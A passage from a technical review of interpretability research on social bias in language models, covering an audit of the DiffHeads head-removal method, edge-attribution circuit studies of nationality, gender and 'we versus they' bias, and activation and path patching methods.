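The instruction explained 64% of the variation in the scores, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. Length and the label together explained 52%, and adding the instruction raised this to 78%. So the activity that DiffHeads measures depended more on how the question was asked than on whether the answer was fair.

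The way DiffHeads calculates its score may be one reason. It takes the reference direction from the answer's own opening tokens, and a direct answer opens differently from a step-by-step one, so the same head is measured against a different direction under each instruction. Alam criticises this reference as circular because the heads helped produce the tokens they are scored against. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the instructions matters, since their wording, position and required format all changed together.

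Some of the 64% could also be due to answer length, which averaged about 10 tokens under one instruction and 384 under another. Alam argues against this because the instructions' effects do not rise or fall steadily with length. They were positive for the shortest and longest answers, and negative for the detailed explanations of about 165 tokens. But these are partial effects, which remain after adjusting for other variables. If the adjustment assumed a straight-line relation with length and the real relation was curved, length could still produce this pattern.

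Keeping the instruction fixed removes this problem but exposes another. For the 60 one-sentence answers, the reported figures imply these counts:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two yes-or-no properties go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match:

$$\varphi = \frac{47 \times 12 - 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{47 \times 13 \times 48 \times 12}} \approx 0.95$$

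The zero in the table arises because the program labels an answer unfair only if it finds the name of the chosen group. The 12 fair answers in the last column reflect the model's one-sentence refusals, in which it tends to write something like "not determined by gender" without mentioning men or women.

A head that helps the model write the word "men" would therefore look the same as a head that makes it prefer men. Length and whether an answer names a group together explained 53% of the variation in the scores, while length and the fairness label explained 55%. That difference means nothing, because naming a group and the fairness label can be told apart in only one of the 60 answers.

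Alam measured this overlap only for one-sentence answers. Longer refusals often name both groups, so the overlap may be weaker there. But the overlap probably affects the original DiffHeads too, because a model that chooses between men and women almost always has to name one of them.

Researchers could separate the two by comparing answers that choose a group with answers that name both and treat them equally, such as "men and women are equally trustworthy". They could also label the groups A and B and have the model answer with a letter. Alam suggests measuring the probabilities of fixed answers, comparing answers of similar length, or keeping the prompt the same. Keeping the prompt the same would not be enough, since the one-sentence answers all came from the same instruction and still had the problem.

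Methods that compare matched sentences, such as Jahan's ROBIN, avoid differences in length. Alam argues that they have a similar weakness, because the two versions differ only in a word like "he" or "she", so a head could respond to the word without carrying a stereotype.

### What happened when Alam removed the heads

Alam also tested the repair, because a score that is hard to interpret can still identify the right heads. The published description does not specify which layer's vectors should supply the reference direction, so Alam tried two readings, one using the final layer and the other each head's own layer. In Qwen, the two resulting sets of ten heads had only two in common.

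Before any heads were removed, 76.2% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 70.8% of Llama's were unfair. After the removals, the results were:

| Model | Reference direction | Unfair after removal | Unfair answers that became fair | Fair answers that became unfair | Unclassifiable, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
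| Llama | Same layer | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | 58.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 25 |

In the first three tests, unfairness stayed about the same or rose. Alam excluded the fourth because so many of the answers were unclassifiable.

For comparison, Alam removed ten random sets of heads from each model, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. Among sets that left no more than 20% of the answers unclassifiable, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100% in Qwen and from 60.3% to 88.6% in Llama. Removing the selected heads gave rates well inside these ranges.

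Such wide ranges make a single random control almost useless. Qwen's 77.5% would look much better than a random set that gave 100%, but worse than one that gave 64.1%. However, the largest fall from any usable random set was 12 points, whereas Han and colleagues reported falls of 21 to 29. So an unlucky choice of random heads probably doesn't explain their results by itself, although the two studies used different questions and may have removed different numbers of heads.

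### Could the test have found an effect?

Finding no effect means little if the experiment could not have detected one, so a positive control tests an intervention that should have an effect. Alam reversed the selection, choosing heads that scored high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Removing these heads turned 8 of Qwen's 19 refusals and 13 of Llama's into choices. No choices became refusals in either model.

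If removing heads had no systematic effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of all 8 going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or about 0.8%, and for 13 it would be about 0.02%. A second selection of mostly different heads gave similar results, with 8 refusals lost and 1 gained in Qwen and 16 lost in Llama.

The experiment could clearly detect changes in refusal, but it is less clear that the score had found heads specialised for refusing. In Qwen, three of the nine usable random sets removed more refusals than the reversed selection did, with losses of 12, 16 and 19. The evidence is better for Llama, where the reversed selection raised unfairness beyond the range of the random sets.

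In the second row of the table, removing Qwen's supposed bias heads, as selected with the same-layer reference, also turned eight refusals into choices. Heads on both sides of the comparison thus seemed to support refusing. Alam takes this as a sign that the score carries information about refusal but does not separate heads that cause bias from heads that prevent it.

The persona had a much larger effect than any of the selected heads. On another set of 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair direct answers 96.7% of the time with the persona and 18.0% without it. Adding an instruction to be fair while keeping the persona lowered the rate to 27.9%. Removing the selected heads did not change the rate. Without the persona, only 5 of the 60 original questions produced unfair answers, too few for selecting heads.

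### When broken text looks fair

In the excluded test on Llama, unfairness fell from 70.8% to 58.2%, which would have been the audit's only success for DiffHeads. But the result depends heavily on how one counts the 25 of 80 answers that were neither recognisable choices nor refusals.

The 58.2% is 32 unfair answers out of the 55 that the program could classify. If the other 25 all counted as fair, the rate would be 40% (32 of 80), and the repair would look excellent. If they all counted as unfair, the rate would be 71% (57 of 80), and the repair would have made no difference.

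Alam attributes the apparent improvement to damaged text. The ablation disturbed Llama's next-word predictions more than any other ablation, which supports this explanation. But a separate check for signs of garbled text, such as doubled words and repeated lines, flagged only one of the 80 answers. The check misses subtler damage, and some of the answers may have made sense without fitting the program's rules. The test is inconclusive, so it shouldn't count as a success.

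An earlier experiment on Qwen shows the danger more clearly. Removing one random set of heads reduced the number of unfair answers from 98 to 80 out of 100, but 18 of the other 20 answers were unclassifiable, and 34 of the 100 showed signs of garbling. Among the answers that could be classified, 97.6% were unfair, almost the same as before. Alam admits that an earlier version of the analysis counted unclassifiable answers as fair, which made random damage look like a reduction in bias.

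The judge in the original DiffHeads study could answer only "Fair" or "Unfair", so it had to give any garbled answer one of these labels. Han and colleagues tested the edited models on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but did not report how many of the models' answers to the fairness questions made sense. Llama lost almost seven points on general knowledge, which suggests at least some damage. Counting the garbled answers would show whether this damage affected the fairness score.

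### What Han and colleagues could reply

The strongest objection to the audit is that Alam may have removed the wrong heads. The published description doesn't specify how many heads to select, and its equation for the selected set is inconsistent with its text and diagram. Alam took the top 20 heads for each kind of answer and dropped those on both lists, which left ten. Two reasonable readings of the reference direction gave mostly different heads, so a third could too.

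The smaller scale may also have mattered. Alam used 60 questions to select heads instead of drawing on a pool of 2,516. Scores from two halves of the data agreed closely, so random noise is unlikely to be the main problem. But a small set of questions may miss some kinds of bias. Alam also ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, without checking whether this changed the ranking of the heads.

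The number of test questions is less of a problem. If DiffHeads lowered unfairness by 20 points, about 16 of the 80 answers would change, and the audit detected smaller changes than that.

The labels are another weakness. The audit's author was the only human annotator, and the labeling program read only the first 250 characters of each answer. Removing the selected heads roughly doubled the length of the answers, and the program's labels matched the annotator's on only 69.6% of answers longer than 250 characters. Correcting for these labeling errors never made the repair look better, but the correction relies on very few examples.

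The reported improvement did not replicate in the audit, but the audit was only one attempt to follow the published description, and the original numbers may still be correct. Han and colleagues could settle much of this by publishing the list of heads they removed and the models' answers before and after removing them. Other researchers could then check for broken text, test many random sets of heads and see which groups the models still favoured.

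### What different controls can rule out

A control can rule out only the particular explanation it tests. Kendiukhov (2026) encountered this problem in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, which examines Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in individual cells. Geneformer's attention patterns seemed to reflect which genes regulate others, so Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well they matched known regulatory relationships and removed the best-matching ones.

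Kendiukhov tested whether attention could still identify the genes that respond when researchers suppress another gene, after some heads were removed. Removing the top 50 heads changed the AUC from 0.704 to 0.701, which is not a significant difference. Removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concluded that the supposed regulatory heads mattered less than random ones.

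The comparison with random heads is less reliable than it seems. Removing 20 random heads had a significant effect but removing 50 did not, so the result seems to depend on which heads were drawn. As with the audit of DiffHeads, the comparison needs more than one random set.

Kendiukhov also confirmed that the interventions affected the model. Replacing the top-ranked heads' attention patterns with uniform ones changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads, but performance on the gene task hardly changed. However, the study had no decisive positive control, so the test might still have been unable to detect regulatory heads, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Alam designed the reversed selection partly to address the same problem.

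Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue for testing explanations against chance more generally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. A search through Qwen's 784 heads carries the same risk. At the usual 5% threshold, about 39 heads would pass by chance even if none were connected with bias.

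Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on models that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. If $B$ is the number of such comparisons and $b$ is how many of them give a result at least as strong as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

In one experiment, classifiers predicted from BERT's internal vectors whether a film review was positive. They beat guessing at every layer of the trained model. But classifiers using vectors from 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. Much of what the classifiers needed apparently did not depend on BERT's training.

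The same formula works for random sets of heads. Alam recommends at least ten sets, and Yasser and colleagues used ten for CLIP, but with ten sets the smallest possible $p$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. This test needs at least 19 sets to reach 0.05.

A model with random weights could not write answers to the questions used in DiffHeads, so that study would need another comparison. For comparison, Alam shuffled the fairness labels. Scores from two halves of Qwen's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the real labels, and this agreement almost disappeared when the labels were shuffled. The heads were therefore responding to a real difference between the two groups of answers, but shuffling could not show whether that difference was stereotyping, wording or the presence of a group's name. Méloux and colleagues distinguish errors caused by chance from this kind of error, in which a study measures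 something other than what it makes a claim about.

### Which harm does the score stand for?

Statistical controls can't determine whether a measure should be called "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful. About 16% gave a vague motivation or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on the system's performance instead.

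The review distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, for example by rejecting qualified job applicants. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence. Of the 146 papers, 21% mentioned allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

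The DiffHeads study has a similar mismatch. It is motivated partly by a system for writing radiology reports that underestimated the care Black patients needed, but it measures whether a chat model agrees to say which of two groups is more trustworthy. A model could refuse every such question and still underestimate a patient's needs.

Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harms matter in their own right, so a test of stereotyping doesn't have to predict medical decisions to be worthwhile. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the question about trustworthiness, the harm might be that the model presents women as less trustworthy than men. A measure of that harm would have to record which group the model chose, but the unfairness score is the same whether the model chose men or women.

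## Is there a single circuit behind a bias, and is it stable?

A head can affect a model's answer only through what it passes to later components or directly to the output. Some researchers therefore look for bias in these connections, or edges, and call the most important ones a bias circuit. These edges often change when the prompt is reworded slightly or the model is trained further on unrelated text, which suggests that a bias doesn't have one fixed circuit.

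### Scoring edges with a gradient

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges, so patching every edge separately would take over 32,000 runs for each prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much cheaper estimate called edge attribution patching. It starts from a clean prompt, such as "The nurse said that", and a corrupted one, such as "The carpenter said that". Let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ be what an edge $E$ carries on the two prompts, and let $L$ be the measure of interest, such as the pronoun margin. Then

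$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The left side is the real effect of patching the edge. On the right, the first factor is how much the edge's signal differs between the prompts, and the second is how fast $L$ responds to a small change in that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass give both factors for every edge. Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keep the top ones, so a high rank doesn't show whether an edge promotes the stereotype or opposes it.

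The estimate assumes that $L$ responds linearly, and it can be badly wrong. When Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching on a task about Python documentation, it explained only 27% of the variance and tended to overstate the effects about twofold. It also fails wherever the gradient is zero, which can happen when either of two edges is enough on its own. Even so, on two of three tasks the method was better than the slower ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

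### Nationality and gender

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) used this method on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. To test for nationality bias, they gave the models the prompt "Afghan people are so", repeated it with 223 other nationalities, and had a classifier judge whether each of the ten most likely next words made the sentence positive or negative. To test for gender bias, they used 320 professions in sentences like "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised" and counted male and female words. The corrupted prompts replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the profession with "broadcaster", because the models had shown little bias for either.

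In most of the analysis, $L$ was the total probability of the positive or male words. Chandna and colleagues found that the important edges were concentrated in certain layers, such as layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 small, but in Llama 2 those layers were 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, or 14 of the 32. Lowering $L$ by 90% required removing the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama 2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. They describe the bias as encoded in a few edges. If the percentages refer to all the edges, 40% of GPT-2 small is about 13,000 edges, and removing that much of a network would probably disrupt almost any behaviour.

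The top-ranked edges are not specific to bias either. Chandna and colleagues list the top three for 20 combinations of model, sentence and direction of bias. The first edge runs from the last MLP to the output in 16 of them, and from the input to the first MLP in the other four. Nearly any next-word prediction would use both edges.

The lower-ranked edges changed a great deal. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality sentence hardly changes its meaning, but the new edges overlapped little with the original ones. The gender sentences about a doctor's miracle and a doctor's mistake shared many edges. Nationality and gender shared almost none, and a second method based on learned features instead of heads and MLPs gave a similar result. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the model represents different biases in separate modules. But the nationality measure counts positive words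 and the gender measure counts male words, so the edges could differ because the model is producing different kinds of answers.

They also trained the models further, once on text that praised every nationality and once on Shakespeare. Both changed the top edges noticeably, although they report that the Shakespeare training did not change the bias.

To see what else the edges do, Chandna and colleagues patched the top 400 in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. They then tested the models on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, and on finding names in text. These are five of their twelve results:

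| Model | Bias prompt | Change in bias | Change on CoLA | Change on finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 small | Doctor's mistake | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Doctor's miracle | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama 2 | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

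Chandna and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping other abilities. The last row is a clear exception. The losses in the other rows are hard to interpret because the experiment had no random edges for comparison.

### "We" and "they"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) did include random edges in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They studied whether models write more positively about "us" than about "them", using the same three models and Llama 3 8B. Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four sentence frames, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The score is the probability of happy words minus that of unhappy words among the most likely next words, with happy and unhappy words identified from a published list of word ratings.

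They corrupted the prompts in two ways, by replacing "liberals" with "abc" or "we" with "they". They used the first for their main analysis because its circuits came closer to the full model's score. But that corruption leaves "we" in place, so the edges it picks out carry information about the identity and may have little to do with the contrast between us and them.

The scores are also puzzling because the reported average is higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts in all four models (0.293 versus 0.277 in GPT-2 small). Taken literally, this means the models were more positive about "them". Perhaps Prama and colleagues reversed the sign for "they" prompts, although their formula doesn't include that step. When the models wrote 30 tokens instead of one, the "we" text was more positive in all four, as expected.

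To test whether a small circuit reproduces the score, they ablated everything except the top 30 edges and measured the gap:

$$\Delta = |L(\text{full model}) - L(\text{top 30 edges})|$$

The last column assumes that the circuit scored lower than the full model.

| Model | Full model, "we" prompts | Gap $\Delta$ | Share of the score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% |
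| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% |

For "they" prompts, the share was between 15% and 31%. Prama and colleagues say that the circuits recover a substantial portion of the signal, and they rank Llama 2 first because it has the smallest gap. But Llama 2 also has the smallest score to recover, and it ranks third by share. Thirty edges are less than a thousandth of the edges in GPT-2 small, so recovering 39% would be impressive if a random set of 30 recovered nothing, but that comparison is missing. If the ablated edges carried their values from the "abc" prompt, even an empty circuit might score above zero, since "We are so" alone makes positive words likely.

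In another of their results, estimated importance appeared much more concentrated in a few edges, but patching those edges had little effect on bias. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 5% of edges lowered the attribution score by at least 90%, while patching the top 5% lowered the bias score itself by only 5.7%.

How much the edges change after further training varies widely between models, whether or not the training targets the bias. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the bias. GPT-2 small kept 92% of its "we" edges, Llama 3 kept about half, and Llama 2 kept 2%. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98% of its "we" edges. Llama 3 kept none, although it kept 84% of the edges for both kinds of prompt combined.

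They also describe the circuits as unstable under a different corruption, but their evidence is weak. The gap they report changed little, from 0.168 to 0.181 in GPT-2 small and from 0.150 to 0.185 in Llama 3. It also doesn't measure how much the circuits overlap, since two circuits with similar gaps could share all their edges or none.

The comparison with random edges is the most informative part of the study. The table shows the results of patching the top 1% of edges and of patching the same number of randomly chosen active edges. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, and WikiText-2 measures how well it predicts Wikipedia articles.

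| Model | Edges patched | Fall in bias score | Fall on CoLA | Fall on HellaSwag | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Top-ranked | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 440 |
| GPT-2 small | Random | 1.6% | 13.0% | 5.5% | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | Top-ranked | 14.8% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 2,020 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | 5.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% | 1,536,265 |
| Llama 2 7B | Top-ranked | 26.4% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 6,256 |
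| Llama 2 7B | Random | 6.3% | 16.4% | 65.6% | 8,023 |
| Llama 3 8B | Top-ranked | 35.6% | 20.7% | 54.0% | 101,349 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 9.9% | 19.0% | 50.4% | 303,301 |

Patching the top-ranked edges lowered the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones, so the ranking does find edges that affect the score more than most. But patching also badly damaged the models' ability to predict text. Several results show a higher perplexity than uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give (about 50,000 for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3), and a lower bias score means very little in a model that damaged.

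Prama and colleagues' experiment shows that patching 1% of a model's edges is destructive, but not that the bias edges are unusually important for language. They conclude that the bias pathways are entangled with general language ability. By their own criterion, that would mean patching the bias edges does more damage than patching random edges. Patching random edges did about as much damage, and on WikiText-2 it did more.

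Their results for larger sets of edges need checking. With 5% of edges patched, the perplexity increases for the three larger models are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63. With 10% patched, all three increases end in 0,336.20. Separate measurements would hardly ever share so many final digits, so that part of the table probably contains an error.

The two studies also found the important edges in different layers of Llama 2. Chandna and colleagues found them mainly in the first 12 layers and the last two, while Prama and colleagues found them in layers 16 to 23. The studies examined different biases, used different measures, and divided the model differently, into 1,592,881 edges in one study and 542,257 in the other.

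### Many circuits can fit the same behaviour

Edges might also differ between searches because there is no unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation "non-identifiable" if several incompatible explanations pass the same tests.

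One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues tested every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, for each, an average of more than 500 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

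They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a step's value with the one it has for another input, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the two outputs agreed. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and each matched the network in several places.

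This ambiguity is separate from self-repair because several explanations fit the same intact network. A circuit that perfectly reproduces the bias score for a stereotype may not be the only one that does, and it may not show which steps lead from "nurse" to "she".

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to predict the model's behaviour or allow people to control it, and several circuits might do that equally well. But that isn't enough to support a claim that the bias is located in a particular circuit. The experiments used tiny networks and logical functions, so the number of alternatives in a language model could be very different.

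### Different edges, same mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the question in real language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their main task is copying: after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency groups and a mixed control. With ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

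They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In Pythia-1.4B, the similarity averaged 0.366 between circuits from different frequency groups and 0.385 between circuits extracted from different samples of words in the same group. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, so the low similarity across groups is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

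Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other groups' words to find out whether circuits with different edges also function differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own group and 86% on the others. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialisation".

They also started from the core of edges found in all five conditions, added one group's remaining edges and measured the gain in accuracy:

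$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the group's own words}}$$

If the added edges were specialised, this would be close to 0, but it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The result is less striking than it looks, because the gains equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably included many that several groups share. We would expect those shared edges to help with all of these groups.

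A different experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between prompts from the same frequency group and prompts from different ones. The model evidently represents the word to be copied in much the same way whether it is rare or common.

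They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06.

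However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer groups reached 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common groups reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Circuits also transferred broadly in a second task, matching verbs to their subjects. None of the experiments involved social bias.

Neither bias study ran a transfer test, though one would be simple for the nationality sentences. Researchers could keep only the edges found with "Afghan people are so", run the model on "As expected, Afghan people are so", and measure how much of the original score remains. If most of it does, the two sets of edges probably belong to one mechanism. The test is informative only if the circuit first works on its own prompts, and a circuit that recovers 14% to 39% of the score does not.

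Ranking edges by gradient may be part of the difficulty. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG, an improved version of edge attribution patching, on the copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, its circuits reached 2% to 15% accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88% to 96%. Scoring each edge separately can select edges that don't connect into a working path. A circuit of 30 edges chosen this way could easily have the same problem.

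### Separating a stereotype from demographic knowledge

A repair can damage useful knowledge as well as general language ability. A model should be able to recognise that "María" is usually a woman's name without assuming that every nurse is a woman. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether researchers can remove the assumption while keeping the knowledge.

They asked Gemma-2-9B to label names by race or gender, which is a reasonable use of demographic information, and to label professions in the same way, which invites stereotypes. They then removed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. For professions, they measured how far the distribution $P$ of the model's labels was from a reference distribution $R$:

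$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race and gender, $R$ gives every label the same share. If the model labelled engineers male 90% of the time, the result would be $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. An even split would give 0, but so would random labels, which is why the name task is an essential check.

Shan and Mueller selected features in several ways, including by attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much a feature affects the answer, and by how closely a feature's activity correlates with a demographic label.

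| Features removed | Change in stereotyping of professions | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, by correlation | Little improvement | −14.5% |

The first two rows show that some stereotyping can be removed while recognition stays nearly intact. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms are independent, which is too strong because about 94% of the gender bias remained and may well depend on the same features as recognition. They also describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with demographic recognition, which is hard to reconcile with independence. Removing only the race features that both methods had selected kept accuracy on names but could raise the bias by more than 95%.

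The effects differed widely between jobs, which the averages don't show. Removing the race features chosen by attribution reduced bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Gender bias didn't change at all for most professions. Many of the features chosen by attribution responded to formal or technical language, not to demographic words. Removing them could affect how the model handles formal text, which a test with names wouldn't detect.

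Removing features can backfire when the information is partly legitimate, as with education, since some jobs do require a degree. For education, $R$ came from US labour statistics. Removing features chosen by attribution increased the divergence by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession. The divergence fell by 30.7% when the features were chosen by correlation instead.

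A model can also represent a stereotype without relying on that representation when it writes. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* trained a classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the outputs of attention heads. The classifier was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the individual values in those outputs, chosen for their importance to the classifier, reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing important values inside the models moved the StereoSet score, where 50 means no preference, only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 small and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

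The thesis attributes this to redundancy. A simpler possibility is that the values chosen for their importance to the classifier carried information about the words themselves and never had much effect on the model's preference. A classifier that saw only GPT-2's starting vectors for the words, before any head had acted, was also right 73% of the time. It could do well just by learning that "dirty" appears in stereotyped sentences more often than "clean".

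### What unstable edges refute

If two searches for the same bias return different edges, neither list can be the single circuit behind it. Because each list is only one sample, researchers should repeat the search on different prompts before attributing a change in edges to new wording or further training. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same frequency group. Chandna's and Prama's studies don't report this kind of overlap between repeated searches, so some of the instability they found may come from the search itself.

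The same heads can keep their roles while the search picks different connections between them, so unstable edges do not show that the bias is spread throughout the model or that no particular head matters. In the copying experiments, almost all the heads known to do the copying were in the core shared by every frequency group, even though most of the edges in the largest model were not. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the components in that core, instead of only the selected ones, raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which means that a claim about a head can hold even when a claim about its edges does not. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that keeping all these connections makes a circuit look more faithful than it is.

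Further training can also change the mechanism itself, as it did when Chhabra and colleagues turned a backup head into a name mover. Llama 2 lost 98% of its "we" edges after further training on Shakespeare. Its mechanism might have changed in this way, or edges that do the same work might only have changed rank. Patching the old edges in the newly trained model would help distinguish these explanations. If that still lowered the bias score much more than patching random edges, the old edges would still matter, even though they no longer ranked near the top.

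## Which causal methods support a claim about where a bias comes from?

No single method shows that a bias comes from a particular attention head. Swapping activations between matched prompts can show that a head affects a biased answer, and path patching can show how the effect reaches the output. Other methods test directions inside a component, or learned features that don't correspond to any one head. All of these methods can give misleading results about a head when later components compensate for it or counteract it. They don't all fail in the same way, so it helps to combine them.

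In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that locate a behaviour from methods that steer it, and criticise earlier surveys for often failing to separate the two. The distinction matters for bias because an intervention can change a biased answer without changing whatever normally produces it.

### Patching in both directions

Suppose a researcher compares "The nurse said that" with "The broadcaster said that", and the model has no preference between "she" and "he" for broadcasters. Noising puts a head's broadcaster output into the nurse sentence, which corrupts a clean run. Denoising puts the head's nurse output into the broadcaster sentence, which restores part of the preference missing there.

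If $m$ is the pronoun margin and $a$ the head's output, the two effects are

$$\text{Corrupting} = m(\text{nurse}) - m(\text{nurse} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{broadcaster}}))$$

$$\text{Restoring} = m(\text{broadcaster} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{nurse}})) - m(\text{broadcaster})$$

If every component's contribution simply added to the others, the two numbers would be equal. When they differ, the difference says something about how the heads are related. In these invented models, the margin is 2 for the nurse and 0 for the broadcaster:

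| How heads A and B are related | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B acts only if A's signal is missing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both act, and a later neuron removes the surplus | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The model needs both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation gives identical results for the models in the first two rows. Restoring distinguishes them because it uses B's output from a normal run, in which a dormant backup contributes nothing. For the same reason, restoring is a poor way to find backups.

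A later neuron that cancels a fixed share of whatever the head writes shrinks the effects in both directions equally, so neither direction reveals it. Agreement between the two directions therefore doesn't prove that self-repair is absent, and the researcher still has to measure the head's direct effect.

The result also depends on the contrasting sentence. A sentence about a broadcaster removes the signal, while "The man said that" reverses it and introduces ordinary grammatical gender. The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, so that each output goes back into the matching position.

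### Path patching

When a researcher replaces a head's whole output, every later component can respond. Path patching changes only what travels along a chosen route. To test the route from one head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver), a researcher would:

1. Run both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the nurse sentence with the sender's output from the broadcaster sentence, hold the other heads at their normal values, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
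3. Run the nurse sentence again with nothing changed except the receiver's input, which takes the value from step 2.
4. Measure the change in the margin.

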